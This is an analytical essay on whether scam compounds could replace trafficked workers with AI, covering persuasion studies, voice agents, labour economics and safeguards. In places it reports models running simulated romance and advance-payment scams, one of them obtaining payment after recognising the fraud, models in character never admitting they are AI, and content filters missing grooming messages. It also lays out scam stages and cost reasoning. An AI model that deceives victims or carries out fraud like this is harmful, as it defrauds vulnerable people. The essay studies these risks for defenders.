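Counting true and false arguments together, Claude started the quiz about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders, but it lost about one point with each further question while their results stayed steady. If that trend had continued, its lead would have disappeared at about the fourteenth question. The decline was clear only when Claude argued for wrong answers. Quiz takers followed its advice 73 per cent of the time until they had firmly resisted one of its false arguments, and 60 per cent afterwards. Resisting a human persuader made almost no difference to how often people followed that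 person later.

This matters for getting the money because the closer has to ask more than once. Martin may pay the first invented fee, but by the second request he has started to doubt the person asking. Still, when people lost trust in Claude, its persuasiveness fell only to the level of the human persuaders, and the model dates from 2024.

The quiz also had much lower stakes than a scam that takes someone's life savings. Someone who gave in to Claude lost a small reward, often on a question they had no strong view about. The rules banned them from searching the web, whereas Martin can look up the trading site or ask his daughter.

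### Debaters, canvassers and a £1 bonus

AI has since beaten much stronger opponents. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, a persuader had up to ten exchanges to change someone's opinion of a British policy. The human persuaders included the best performers from a persuasion tournament, 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and 19 professional canvassers. The most successful could win £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved opinions on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about an unrelated topic.

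| Persuader | Shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top tournament performers | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI (first two experiments) | 13.9 |

The coaching took about eight hours. Debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The coaching narrowed the gap but didn't close it. None of the 275 people who acted as persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

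When the researchers made the AI's messages about as short and slow as the coached debaters', it lost its lead and did exactly as well as they did. At full speed, its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. Most of its advantage seems to have come from how much it said, since its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12 when it was slowed down.

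The slower version is the better guide to fraud, because Martin would soon realize that a woman who answers him with 300 words in under a second isn't real. It still matched some of the best debaters in the world, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI can't improvise against a wary person, at least in a short text conversation. It is less clear how it would compare with a closer, because debaters train to win arguments about policy and don't specifically practice calming frightened investors.

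In a result relevant to invented fees and delays, false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. People whose partner made more false claims were hardly more likely to feel that the partner had lied. Martin has one advantage over the people in the study, because he can see that his money hasn't arrived.

The fourth experiment involved small amounts of real money. People talked either to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and Claude raised it by 21.3 pence. However, the canvassers had to type, and they had presumably learned to persuade people by speaking to them.

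The effects faded. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new donation. This fading would limit any lasting influence on a charity's donors, but it would hardly help Martin, because changing his mind later can't recover a payment he has already made.

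### From changing a mind to moving money

How well an AI changes people's opinions may not predict how well it gets them to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models talk to 14,779 British adults about real petitions. The conversations raised the share who signed by 13 percentage points in one experiment and 20 in another. But the versions of the AI that changed opinions most were no better than the others at getting signatures. The researchers compared only 15 versions in the first experiment and eight in the second, so they could have missed a moderate link, but they found no sign of a strong one.

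Of eight strategies, supplying facts about the issue was among the best for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures. Supplying a lot of information, which beat the debaters, might therefore do little for a closer. But the AI's effect on signing was mostly among people who already supported the cause. When the closer takes over, Martin has had weeks of affection and has probably seen a small profit, so he is more like a supporter who hasn't signed yet than an opponent. He becomes harder to persuade once he can't get his money out.

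AI can also influence how people spend and invest. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 61 per cent of people chose a sponsored book after talking to an AI that was trying to sell it, compared with 22 per cent when the book had a sponsored place in search results. Choosing at random would have given 20 per cent. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In the financial part, Gemini promoted one of two invented funds. It changed more people's investment choices than one-sided information cards did, and led more people to stake a small bonus on their choice. Explicitly telling it to use manipulative tactics, such as false urgency, made no significant difference to how many staked money. Neither study compared the AI with a human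 salesperson, so neither shows whether AI sells better than a person.

People can also find an AI convincing without giving up any more money. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed it with ChatGPT, some with another participant and some with nobody. They rated ChatGPT much more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but offered the charity an average of £26 after talking to ChatGPT, £28 after talking to a person and £30 with no advice. These differences could easily be due to chance.

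In this experiment, ChatGPT was instructed to advise people, not to raise donations, and when it suggested an amount, it was about the same as the human advisers' suggestions. So the result is weak evidence that AI can't persuade people to hand over larger sums. It is better evidence that trust ratings, like those Gressel and colleagues collected after their week of chatting, don't show whether anyone would pay. ChatGPT also endorsed what people were planning in 87 per cent of conversations, compared with 47 per cent for the human advisers. A closer often has to do the opposite and talk a victim out of a sensible plan to stop.

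### Answering a customer's objections

Sales conversations resemble extraction more closely, because the seller has to answer customers' objections on the spot. *Selling in the Wild* (2026), which includes a randomised field trial, measured how often a customer raised an objection and the seller resolved it. In conversations with engaged customers, human sales staff did this 57 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for an agent built on a leading general model and 60 per cent for Javo, an agent trained on real commercial conversations.

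These percentages depend partly on how many customers objected, so they don't directly measure skill. But the difference between the two AI agents suggests that the general model lacked practice more than ability. A gang that tried a general model and found it bad at closing might have judged that model correctly but been wrong to assume the same of all AI.

The general agent also made three offers that it had no authority to make, while Javo made none. Such an offer costs an ordinary shop some money, but it could expose a romance-baiting scam. If an agent promised Martin a withdrawal by Friday, he would have a clear reason to suspect fraud when the money didn't arrive.

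These experiments took place in very different settings. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) combined earlier comparisons of AI and human persuaders and found that context explained much of the variation in their results. The findings from these experiments may therefore not hold for fraud, where the sums are larger and the victim believes the persuader loves him.

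### On the phone

*Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams* (Fang, Bowman and Kang, 2024) tested voice agents built on GPT-4o on five scams, five times each, with a researcher playing a gullible victim. The agents succeeded in nine of the 25 attempts, or 36 per cent. For many of the scams, most failures happened because the agent misheard something, such as a password, and others because it got lost on a bank's complicated website. The researchers deliberately left persuasion out of the test, so the 36 per cent reflects how well the agents could understand speech and use websites in 2024.

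The best evidence on getting real money from people who don't want to pay comes from debt collection. In *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied a Chinese lender that randomly assigned some overdue borrowers to human callers from the start and others to an AI caller that handed over to people on the sixth day. By the fifth day, the AI had collected less than the human callers, a gap equal to 12 per cent of the amount overdue. Within a month, after people had taken over, the gap had shrunk to less than 1 per cent, but it barely narrowed further over the following year.

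In the first call they answered, borrowers were also 21 percentage points less likely to promise the AI they would pay, and those who did promise were less likely to keep their word.

These AI callers were primitive by today's standards. The data run from 2021 to 2023, and the callers sorted whatever a borrower said into one of seven categories before giving a scripted reply. The small amount they collected is therefore weak evidence about whether an LLM could do the job.

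Borrowers may instead have broken their promises because they could easily tell that the voice was synthetic. Choi and colleagues suggest that people feel less obliged to keep a promise to a machine. If so, a better model wouldn't remove the handicap, but a convincing voice might. They cite an earlier sales experiment in which AI callers that didn't disclose they were AI, as a scammer's wouldn't, did as well as proficient human callers. AI callers that began by disclosing it did 80 per cent worse.

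In 2026, AI can already place the calls. *AI Calling At Scale* (Wilkinson, 2026) describes a commercial service that phones people on a user's behalf in more than 40 countries, with live translation. *Following the Flow the Law Requires* (Pornpichitsuwan, Pachtrachai and Kraisingkorn, 2026) reports that LLM voice agents now handle customer calls too. The paper's own agent makes debt-collection calls in Thai but can speak only sentences from an approved list, because the law controls what a collector may say and in what order. A company bound by such rules wants to prevent improvisation, so its results can't show how well the underlying model improvises.

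Phone persuasion may also need less improvisation than it seems. *Cloning a Conversational Voice AI Agent from Call Recording Datasets for Telesales* (2025) chose telesales because the calls follow a predictable sequence, with objections handled just before the attempt to close the sale. Scam compounds' playbooks also contain standard answers to objections. Most victims before Martin probably also wondered about paying the fee from their balance.

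No experiment has yet compared a 2026 voice agent with a skilled person at persuading someone to pay. The text experiments may overstate how well the AI would do. On the phone, both sides talk at about the same speed, so an AI can't overwhelm anyone with 300-word answers. It would still have more facts to draw on than most people, but Hackenburg and colleagues point out that rapport may matter more in speech, and that people might be more or less persuasive when speaking than when writing.

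### A hundred video calls a day

Scam compounds hire people, whom they call "AI models", to appear on video calls while software changes their faces to match the invented person the victim has been messaging. WIRED reported in March 2026 on advertisements for the job, which involves around a hundred live calls a day. According to Malwarebytes' summary of that reporting, scam bosses bring in one of these models when a victim asks for a video call, whether to see their supposed sweetheart or to confirm that an investment is genuine.

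Frank on Fraud's *The AI Model That Scammed My Mom Wants A New Job* describes a Telegram channel where hundreds of men and women seeking work from scam bosses post videos of themselves. The blogger recognised one of them, "Remina", whom scammers had used two months earlier to try to defraud the blogger's mother.

AI may not yet be able to conduct a convincing video call. Face-swapping software alters the appearance of someone who is in front of a camera. To do without that person, a gang would need a system that produced the face, the voice and the words together, quickly enough to avoid awkward pauses. The system would also have to cope with a suspicious victim. Malwarebytes advises people to ask a caller to turn sideways or wave their fingers in front of their face, which is harder for face-swapping software to handle, though it warns that the software is improving.

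The Chinese dating-app studio's hiring supports this technical explanation. Claude held most of the studio's conversations, but the studio still hired people for live video, so it evidently didn't need them for their conversational skills.

The length of the calls supports the same conclusion. A hundred calls a day leaves at most nine minutes for each, even over a 15-hour shift. That is enough to smile, say a few affectionate things and prove that somebody is there, but it isn't long for talking a reluctant person out of their savings. A closer may do most of the persuading by text before and after the call.

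But the job advertisements suggest that gangs also want social skill. According to Malwarebytes, one applicant, a 24-year-old from Uzbekistan who called herself Angel, offered four languages and a year's experience. She asked for $7,000 a month, though nobody has reported what she was paid. Applicants presumably mention what they think employers want, and a gang that needed only a face on video would have little reason to care about her languages.

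Malwarebytes goes further and argues that "a live human can close a scam that a simple chat interaction can't." It offers no figures for this, and it sells a tool for checking suspected scams. Some of the chats OpenAI found mention large payments, which suggests that text may sometimes be enough, although those victims may also have had video calls.

The job therefore probably reflects both a technical gap and a need for someone quick and charming. Future job advertisements could help show how much each matters. If gangs started hiring people only to move in front of a camera while software supplied the voice and words, that would suggest they no longer needed human improvisation on calls. The need for charm would look like a much stronger explanation if gangs kept paying extra for it after fully artificial callers had become common.

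### What no ethical study can test

Researchers cannot let an AI take strangers' savings as an experiment. Gressel and colleagues asked people to install a free app. Akbulut and colleagues used only small bonuses, because deliberately causing real harm would be indefensible, and they list romance among the settings they did not test. Nobody has therefore measured whether AI has the central skills of a closer, such as getting a person to hand over a painfully large sum, to pay again after the first payment has disappeared, or to ignore a bank clerk who says the site is a fraud.

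It is also unclear whether the small experiments overstate or understate AI's ability to persuade people to hand over large sums. A larger sum gives Martin more reason to check the story and ask other people about it. But someone who has already paid $50,000 may badly want to believe that another $5,000 will bring it back, which makes him easier to persuade. Attachment could help an AI for the same reason, though no persuasion experiment has combined it with a serious request for money.

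Debt collection could test some of these skills without defrauding anyone, because many borrowers would prefer not to pay and some make excuses that a caller has to answer. A lender could repeat the Chinese experiment with 2026 voice agents and let them choose their own words within the law. The results would show whether AI can now get money from reluctant people as well as a person can.

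## Is a trafficked worker cheaper than an AI system?

A gang may keep using a person for a job that an AI system could do if the person is more profitable. That depends on how often each succeeds, how much a success is worth and what each costs. Insiders have said that trafficked workers were cheaper. If cost is the whole explanation, the gangs' continued use of these workers is little evidence of the limits of AI.

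Economists usually study automation task by task. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003), Autor, Levy and Murnane treated a job as a bundle of tasks and argued that computers replace people in tasks that follow explicit rules but help them with problem-solving and complex communication. Grooming a victim is complex communication, although gangs have turned much of it into rules.

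*The Race between Man and Machine* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2018) ranks all the tasks in an economy by how much better people are at them than machines. Machines take over tasks in that order, starting with those where people have the least advantage. They stop either because they can't do the next task or because people do it more cheaply, and the stopping point alone doesn't show which reason applies.

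### Two invented cases

A person and an AI may not succeed equally often, so a gang can't just compare their costs. A simple rule is that it picks whichever yields more per lead, a lead being someone it could pursue. The yield is

s × V − c

where s is the chance of success, V is what a success is worth to the gang and c is the cost of trying. The table applies this to two stages of a scam. All the numbers are invented.

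| Stage | Worker | s | V | c | Yield per lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Person | 0.30 | $50,000 | $200 | $14,800 |
| Extraction | AI | 0.28 | $50,000 | $1 | $13,999 |
| Opening | Person | 0.10 | $5 | $0.50 | $0.00 |
| Opening | AI | 0.08 | $5 | $0.01 | $0.39 |

At both stages, the AI succeeds two fewer times in every hundred than a person does. At extraction, those extra failures cost the gang an average of $1,000 per victim, while the AI saves only $199, so the gang keeps the human closer. It uses the AI for the opening, where the extra failures cost an average of 10 cents per lead and the AI saves 49 cents.

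On these numbers, an outsider can learn less about AI's limits from the gang's use of closers than from its use of any other workers, although the argument from the payroll relies heavily on closers because their work takes improvisation. At extraction, the gang would keep its closer even if the AI succeeded 29.5 per cent of the time, so a human closer shows only that the AI is at least slightly worse. At the opening, the gang would use the AI even if it succeeded just once in a hundred attempts, so a person still doing that job would suggest that AI could hardly do it at all.

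The choice also depends on the victim. With these success rates and costs, a closer is worth using only on someone who could lose more than $9,950. By this rule, the gang would use its closer on Martin, the invented dentist, and the AI on a student with $2,000.

A gang should also use the AI whenever it has more groomed victims than its closers can handle, since $13,999 is much better than nothing. Nobody has reported a gang doing this, which may be a small sign that the real gap in ability is wider than two points. But the insiders who spoke to researchers were not in a good position to see whether gangs do this.

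### What a captive costs

Forced workers still cost a gang money. It may buy them from a trafficker, and it has to feed, house and guard them, bribe officials, and risk losing them in a raid. It can offset these costs with ransoms from some of their families. The table shows an invented budget for one captive held for a year.

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Purchase price | $6,000 |
| Food and a bed | $1,800 |
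| Guards and supervisors | $3,000 |
| Rent and bribes | $2,400 |
| Average loss from raids | $800 |
| Average ransom received | −$2,500 |
| Total | $11,500 |

If the captive works 330 shifts, each shift costs about $35. At 100 chats per shift, that is 35 cents per victim per day, or $21 for a two-month courtship. The budget leaves out training, which Gressel and colleagues say takes weeks.

Debts are harder to count because they bring in money only if somebody pays them. Gangs charge captives inflated prices for amenities, and one insider told Gressel and colleagues about a bill for "breathing seaside air". If nobody pays, the debt is a reason to withhold wages and a pretext for not letting the worker leave. A budget that already sets wages at zero shouldn't also subtract the debt from the worker's cost.

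Labour at this price reverses the result of the second case above. Koorimannil, the trafficked worker who spoke to the Associated Press, targeted some 50,000 people in a month, which at $35 a shift comes to about 2 cents each. If an opening message costs 2 cents instead of 50, a person yields 48 cents per lead and the AI still yields 39, so the gang keeps the person. It would now replace him only if the AI came within about 0.2 percentage points of his success rate. The gang's use of people to open conversations is therefore almost as weak a sign of AI's limits as its use of people as closers. Koorimannil also used software built on AI models to reach that many people, so 2 cents is roughly the price of a person with AI help.

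But not everyone in a compound is a captive. Akshit, a trafficked worker, guessed that 40 per cent of the people around him were there willingly, and put their pay at around $5,000 a month. At that rate, a two-month courtship costs about $109 in wages alone. If he was even roughly right, and if the willing workers did the same chatting as everyone else, the low cost of captives doesn't explain why the gang employed the willing workers.

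The comparison also depends on whether the gang already has the worker. The gang can't recover what it paid for a captive unless it can sell him on, and having one fewer worker probably doesn't change the rent or the bribes. If the gang would save only his food and bed by replacing him, he costs about $3.30 per courtship. It might make sense for a gang to keep the captives it has even if AI is cheaper than buying more, so falling AI prices should affect recruitment before they reduce the number of people already held.

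### Paying for control

Guards and bribes are more than overheads, because they replace part of the wage. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, model an employer who can spend money on making it harder for workers to refuse. They call this spending "guns", but it includes guards, confiscated papers and political connections as well as actual weapons. The employer's profit from one worker is

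P × y − w − η × χ(g)

Here y is what the worker produces, P is its price, w is the wage and g is the amount of coercion. The cost of coercion is η × χ(g), where χ rises faster and faster as g grows, and η depends on laws, institutions and technology. A worker who refuses the job gets what they could have outside it, minus g. More coercion therefore leads workers to accept worse terms, and the employer increases it until the cost of a little more equals the pay it would save.

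In this model, an employer who wants hard work has to pay frequent rewards for good results. Coercion reduces that expense, so he gains most from it when he wants the most effort. Workers with better alternatives are coerced less, and more productive employers coerce more. Acemoglu and Wolitzky also note that coerced workers have often had incomes close to those of comparable free workers, which is another reason not to assume that forced labour costs nothing.

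The model suggests that AI could increase trafficking before reducing it. A captive who speaks no English is worth much more to a gang once ChatGPT can write his messages, which gives the gang more reason to buy and guard workers. In July 2026 the International Organization for Migration reported a rise in trafficking, which fits this prediction but could also just reflect growth in the industry. An AI that took over the captives' work and did it alone would have the opposite effect. In the model, raids raise η, which makes gangs use less coercion.

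Acemoglu and Wolitzky's work on coerced labor offers a possible explanation for why captives don't work in the extraction stage. Coercion is common in work that takes effort and little skill, and rarer in work that takes care or skills specific to one employer. A worker who becomes more valuable to a coercive employer gets coerced more, so he has little reason to learn. We would therefore expect gangs to force people into the operator's scripted job and pay people to do the closer's. This explanation doesn't involve AI, but it also doesn't explain why gangs don't use software in the extraction stage, since incentives to learn don't apply to software.

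### Tractors in the Mississippi Delta

Farmers in the American South had a similar choice between cheap labour and machines. *When the Levee Breaks* (Hornbeck and Naidu, 2013) studies what happened when some of them suddenly lost the labour. White planters relied on Black workers and sharecroppers, whom they kept from leaving through law, violence and promises of protection from other people's violence. Machines for planting and cultivating existed well before the 1930s, but Southern farms hardly used them, even though replacing mules and horses with tractors was associated with a 30 per cent cut in labour for that work.

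In 1927 the Mississippi broke its levees in 145 places and flooded 26,000 square miles. Planters controlled many of the refugee camps and tried to stop their workers from leaving, sometimes by force. Many Black families left for the North anyway. By November, an engineering magazine reported that most families had left some districts and that farm-machinery salesmen were busy there.

Hornbeck and Naidu used census data from 1900 to 1970 to compare flooded counties with unflooded ones in the same state that had looked similar before 1927. The Black population of the flooded counties fell quickly and permanently, and over time their farms became larger and used more machinery. They found no comparable change beside other large Southern rivers that hadn't flooded, which makes it less likely that riverside farms would have mechanised anyway.

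Planters in the Delta in 1925 had cheap workers and were profiting from their labour, so a visitor would have been wrong to conclude from the crowded fields that tractors couldn't plough. Land values did not rise in the flooded counties as farming modernised, which suggests that the planters had not missed a bargain by putting off mechanisation.

Before machines could pick cotton, planters needed many workers for the autumn harvest and tended to hire them for the whole year. A tractor saved little in spring because those workers were already on the farm. A fraud gang that needs people for video calls and awkward moments may be in the same position. Once it has paid for them, it might as well have them chat between calls, even if an AI could do the chatting.

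The comparison works less well for what happens after the workers go, because planters couldn't move their land to a place with more labour, but gangs can relocate after a raid and bring in new recruits. Raids may therefore have to make workers scarce across the whole region before they have the effect that the flood had in Mississippi. The visitor of 1925 could also have checked what the tractor could do by looking at farms elsewhere, since California mechanised its cotton before the South did. The nearest equivalent for fraud gangs is the Chinese dating-app studio, which had no captives and used Claude for most of its chatting.

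### Twenty cents a scam

Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that trafficked labour was cheaper than AI and that cost was the main barrier to automation. Operators would never have seen an AI company's bill, although the AI specialists might have. The paper also lists lower costs as a reason for gangs to automate. Both can be true if AI was too expensive at the time but its price was going to fall.

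*Cheap Date?* (Francis, Bright and Gallacher, 2026) suggests that costs have fallen a long way. The researchers built an artificial online world with a dating site, a social network and webmail, and gave 19 models ten attempts each at running a romance scam. An attempt succeeded if the AI agent emailed its target asking for a bank transfer and included the payment details. According to EconoTimes' *Open-Weight Models Reached Bank-Transfer Request Stage in 21 of 190 Tests* (2026), all 21 successes came from open-weight models. Leading closed models generally stopped earlier, and some of the smaller models couldn't complete every step. A successful run cost about 20 cents, and the researchers conclude that capable open-weight models could cut the cost of such scams by more than 90 per cent.

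The 20-cent figure excludes the 169 failures. EconoTimes separately reports an average of about 30 cents per run. If that average covers all 190 runs, the experiment cost $57, or $2.71 per success. That would be a 90 per cent saving only if the human alternative cost at least $27.

A gang would probably pay less than $2.71 per success, because it would stop using models that refused or got lost. The 19 models had 21 successes between them, so at least one must have succeeded in two or more of its ten attempts. If that model's runs cost the average 30 cents, a gang that used only that model would pay at most $1.50 per success. The researchers used the same set-up for every model and didn't try to get round refusals, so a gang that adapted the set-up or got round refusals might pay even less.

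These prices cover only the model. Gressel and colleagues report that an identity for a dating or social media profile often costs $70 to $100, which is hundreds of times the cost of a successful run. A human operator needs a profile too, so this expense gives neither an advantage unless platforms ban automated accounts sooner. But it makes the saving from AI a smaller share of the total cost. If every courtship needed its own $70 identity, replacing $21 of captive labor with $1.50 of AI would reduce the total by about a fifth. In practice one profile can serve many victims, so the percentage saved would be larger.

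The biggest limitation is that Francis and colleagues programmed the targets to comply, so the experiment can measure the rule's c and the AI's ability to complete the steps, but not s against a real person who might refuse. The researchers list less compliant targets and longer conversations among the things to test next.

A longer conversation would also cost more than 20 cents. Suppose, for illustration, that the AI sends Martin 1,000 messages over two months and reads 5,000 tokens of notes and recent chat before each one. It would read five million tokens in all, which would cost $15 at $3 per million tokens, or $1.50 at 30 cents per million. The replies are short enough to ignore. The table compares these costs with the two prices for a captive's time.

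| | AI at $15 | AI at $1.50 |
|---|---|---|
| New captive at $21 | AI is cheaper | AI is cheaper |
| Existing captive at $3.30 | Captive is cheaper | AI is cheaper |

On these numbers, the insiders could easily have been right in early 2025 if they were comparing the workers they already had with a leading model at full price. They are less likely to be right today. Price also does little to explain why the gang near Poipet was advertising for new chatters in 2026. Even a captive who cost nothing to acquire would cost about $10 per courtship in this budget. The real figures could be quite different, but a captive would have to cost far less than that to be cheaper than an AI at $1.50.

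If cost was the main barrier to using AI, as the insiders said, gangs must have believed that AI could groom victims nearly as well as their workers could. This counts against the argument from the payroll. In the first invented case, a victim who reaches the closer is worth $14,800. Replacing a new captive with the cheap AI saves $19.50 per courtship, and the gang would lose that saving if the AI let slip one more victim in every 760 courtships. A manager who thought AI was clearly worse at grooming would therefore have no reason to look at its price. The gangs may have been wrong about AI's ability, and an operator repeating what a supervisor had said may have been wrong about the barrier.

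A gang gets the low price only if a cheap model will do the work, and *Cheap Date?* found that the leading closed models mostly refused. Their refusals seem to depend on the kind of fraud. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026) tested ten models on a marketplace scam in which a seller takes payment in advance. Of 1,200 test conversations, 737 ended in payment. One model refused every time, but the other nine played the seller in at least half of their conversations. The model labelled Sonnet obtained payment in 78 of its 120 conversations, and in 65 of those it had recognised the scam. The typical successful conversation ended at the third turn, so this is weak evidence about a long romance scam, but it shows that leading models won't always refuse a gang and that a bank can't rely on their refusals for protection.

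### Why scammers drop most people

Gangs screen victims strictly because human time costs money. *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) treats choosing targets as a sorting problem. Most people won't pay, and the scammer can't tell at the start who will. Someone who takes up the scammer's time and then pays nothing is a false positive. When likely victims are rare, false positives can use up all the profit.

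This is Herley's explanation for emails about stranded Nigerian fortunes. The story is so implausible that almost everybody deletes it, and those who reply are unusually likely to believe the rest. A more believable email would bring more replies, including more from people who would pay. But most of the additional replies would come from people who took up the scammer's time and then lost interest, so the email "would yield lower overall profit", as Herley is quoted in Popular Science's *Those Nigerian Scam Emails Spin an Outrageous Yarn for a Reason* (2012).

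The earlier rule shows when a lead stops being worth pursuing. If a courtship costs $21 and a victim who reaches the closer is worth $14,800, the gang breaks even when about one courtship in 700 gets that far. If a courtship costs $1.50, it breaks even at about one in 9,900. Human operators have to be much more selective than the one-in-700 threshold, because they can keep up only so many chats and a hopeless lead takes the place of a better one. An AI system has no such limit, since the gang can run another copy.

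Strict screening also favours people over AI. Suppose an AI brings a third fewer victims to the closer than a person does. If a gang screens so strictly that a person brings one lead in 20 to the closer, the AI's shortfall costs about $247 per courtship, far more than the $19.50 it saves. If the gang hardly screens and a person brings only one lead in 500, the shortfall costs about $10, and the AI is the better choice. A gang that tried an AI only on its screened leads might reject it, even though the same AI could have made money from the leads the gang had discarded.

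Those people would be most at risk if conversation became cheaper. A gang could keep writing to someone who answered once a week or had called the first message a scam, and it could pursue people with much less money. If a victim were worth only $500 by the time he reached the closer, a $21 courtship would have to succeed about once in 24 attempts to break even, and a $1.50 courtship about once in 333. The opening messages might also become more believable, because the gang would no longer need to put sceptics off. Schneier made a similar prediction in 2023, but in 2025 the scammers who wrote to victims invented by Spokoyny and colleagues still asked whether those victims were real.

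If gangs groomed more victims, they would have to hire more closers or let an AI handle the victims who weren't worth the $200 a closer costs. Automated extraction would then show up first in smaller losses, but police and banks tend to look at larger ones.

Cheap AI conversation also helps defenders. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) studies what happens when defenders use AI agents to pose as victims and gather intelligence on scammers who also use them. It describes an arms race in which scammers automate their screening to tell decoys from real people, and defenders improve the decoys to get past it. In the invented figures, a decoy that talks to an AI for two months costs the gang only $1.50, but one that reaches a closer wastes $200. A gang that had automated its grooming would therefore still need to screen people, and would have most reason to do so just before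 handing them to a closer.

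## What else keeps people in these jobs?

A gang might keep a captive even if it had an AI system that groomed victims well and cost less. The system's supplier might cut off the gang's access, or the bosses might not trust the system near the money. A bank might insist on seeing a face. The gang might also have a building full of workers, and managers who know no other way to run a scam. These reasons would keep people in different jobs, so the jobs that people still do are a clue to which reasons matter.

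### Refusals, filters and bans

Leading closed models refuse some of this work, mainly the parts that involve money. In *Cheap Date?* they generally stopped before the request for a bank transfer, but on the Chinese dating apps Claude chatted in character for two weeks.

Developers can also run a filter over what a model writes. Gressel and colleagues tested three of these filters on 250 romance-baiting dialogues, each covering seven days of opening and grooming. GPT-4.1 wrote the dialogues, and three experts on this type of fraud checked 40 per cent of them for realism. The researchers generated other scams and ordinary chats in the same way. The table shows the share of conversations in which a filter flagged at least one message.

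| Conversations | Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | Moderation API (OpenAI) | Perspective (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scams | 97.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Online shopping scams | 75.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Romance-baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chats | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

Every flag on a romance-baiting dialogue was a mistake, so the 18.8 per cent is not a partial success. OpenAI's filter classed one message as harassment because it included the words "I'm rooting for your awkwardness". Each dialogue ran to more than 200 messages, which gave the filters many chances to flag something by mistake. The OpenAI and Google filters look mainly for abusive language, but scammers charm the people they are grooming. Llama Guard also covers fraud, and it caught nearly all the tax scams, which are short and full of threats.

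Gressel and colleagues also tested whether models playing characters invented for their experiment would admit to being AI. They asked GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 five versions of the question, repeating each version 20 times per model. The models did not admit it in any of the 300 answers.

Those were the models and filters of 2025. Even a gang that gets past a filter can lose its account. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that it had banned a coordinated network of accounts around Poipet. Such bans threaten an automated gang more than one that uses people. Closing a single account that runs every chat would stop them all, whereas if 260 operators each have a ChatGPT account, closing one interrupts only one person's work.

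Suppliers of scam software can disappear too. After 007TG shut down in December 2025, C4ADS found that pages advertising it sent visitors to another product, Haiwang SCRM, whose website the Chinese authorities had seized. A gang that had replaced its groomers with either product might well have wanted to bring the groomers back.

Messaging platforms also ban the accounts that scammers write from. Meta told Ang that it had banned over 6.8 million WhatsApp accounts linked to scam centres in the first half of 2025. If 300,000 workers had used them all, each would have lost almost one a week, though many of the accounts had probably never reached a victim and some belonged to scammers elsewhere. The bans affect both people and software, and they create work for whoever has to set up the next account.

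People still handle both the grooming, which filters miss, and the requests that models refuse. If safeguards were the main obstacle to automation, gangs would have automated the grooming and kept people only for those requests. Safeguards may help explain why gangs that depend on leading closed models still use human closers, though a gang could use an open-weight model instead. They explain much less about why gangs keep human operators, except that a gang may want someone as a backup in case a model refuses.

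### Who can be trusted with the money

A closer who tells a victim where to send $50,000 could give out the details of his own account. Gangs seem to guard against this by treating higher-ranking members better. One insider told Gressel and colleagues that pay and privileges rose with each level, and that supervisors could come and go freely. The gang knows where to find a person with those privileges, and he has more to lose by stealing.

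An AI system has no use for stolen money, but whoever sets it up decides which payment details it gives out. Automating extraction would therefore mean trusting a few programmers instead of the closers. Some of those programmers may be captives, and a boss might hesitate to let a captive decide where the money goes. *Cyber Scamming Goes Global*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a computer engineer from Myanmar whom criminals forced to build AI into their operations.

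Bosses are also used to getting results by frightening people. In Insurance Journal's *ChatGPT Was Used ‘to Help Scammers Do Their Thing’* (2025), a former worker, Okindo, said bosses humiliated and beat workers who missed their targets and shocked them with electric batons. After a big win, they had the workers pound drums. None of this would improve a chatbot that was missing its target, so the gang would need somebody who could work out why it was failing.

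Fear of theft is a good explanation for why gangs still use people as closers, since they kept junior staff away from the money even before they had LLMs. But it doesn't explain why they still use people as operators, who never touch the money. A gang worried only about theft would let software do all the grooming and keep a trusted person for the payments.

The managers who banned Chinese models for fear of surveillance had reason to be afraid. China recently executed 11 people linked to scam centres in Myanmar, according to Bloomberg's *AI helps scam centres evade crackdown in South-East Asia, dupe more victims* (2026). But the managers were evidently less afraid of an American company, because their workers used ChatGPT every day and so sent its provider a lot of evidence. Fear of surveillance therefore probably isn't what keeps people in these jobs.

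### Faces and bank accounts

Banks tie each account to a named person with identity documents, so gangs need people to hold the accounts. Financial firms in Britain closed 238,396 suspected mule accounts in 2025, according to a regulator's review listed by AMLP Forum. That figure isn't limited to romance-baiting, and one mule can hold several accounts, but moving stolen money evidently takes many people. Neal Jetton, who leads INTERPOL's cybercrime directorate, told Bloomberg that even a gang with AI will need people to handle the money and coordinate the mules.

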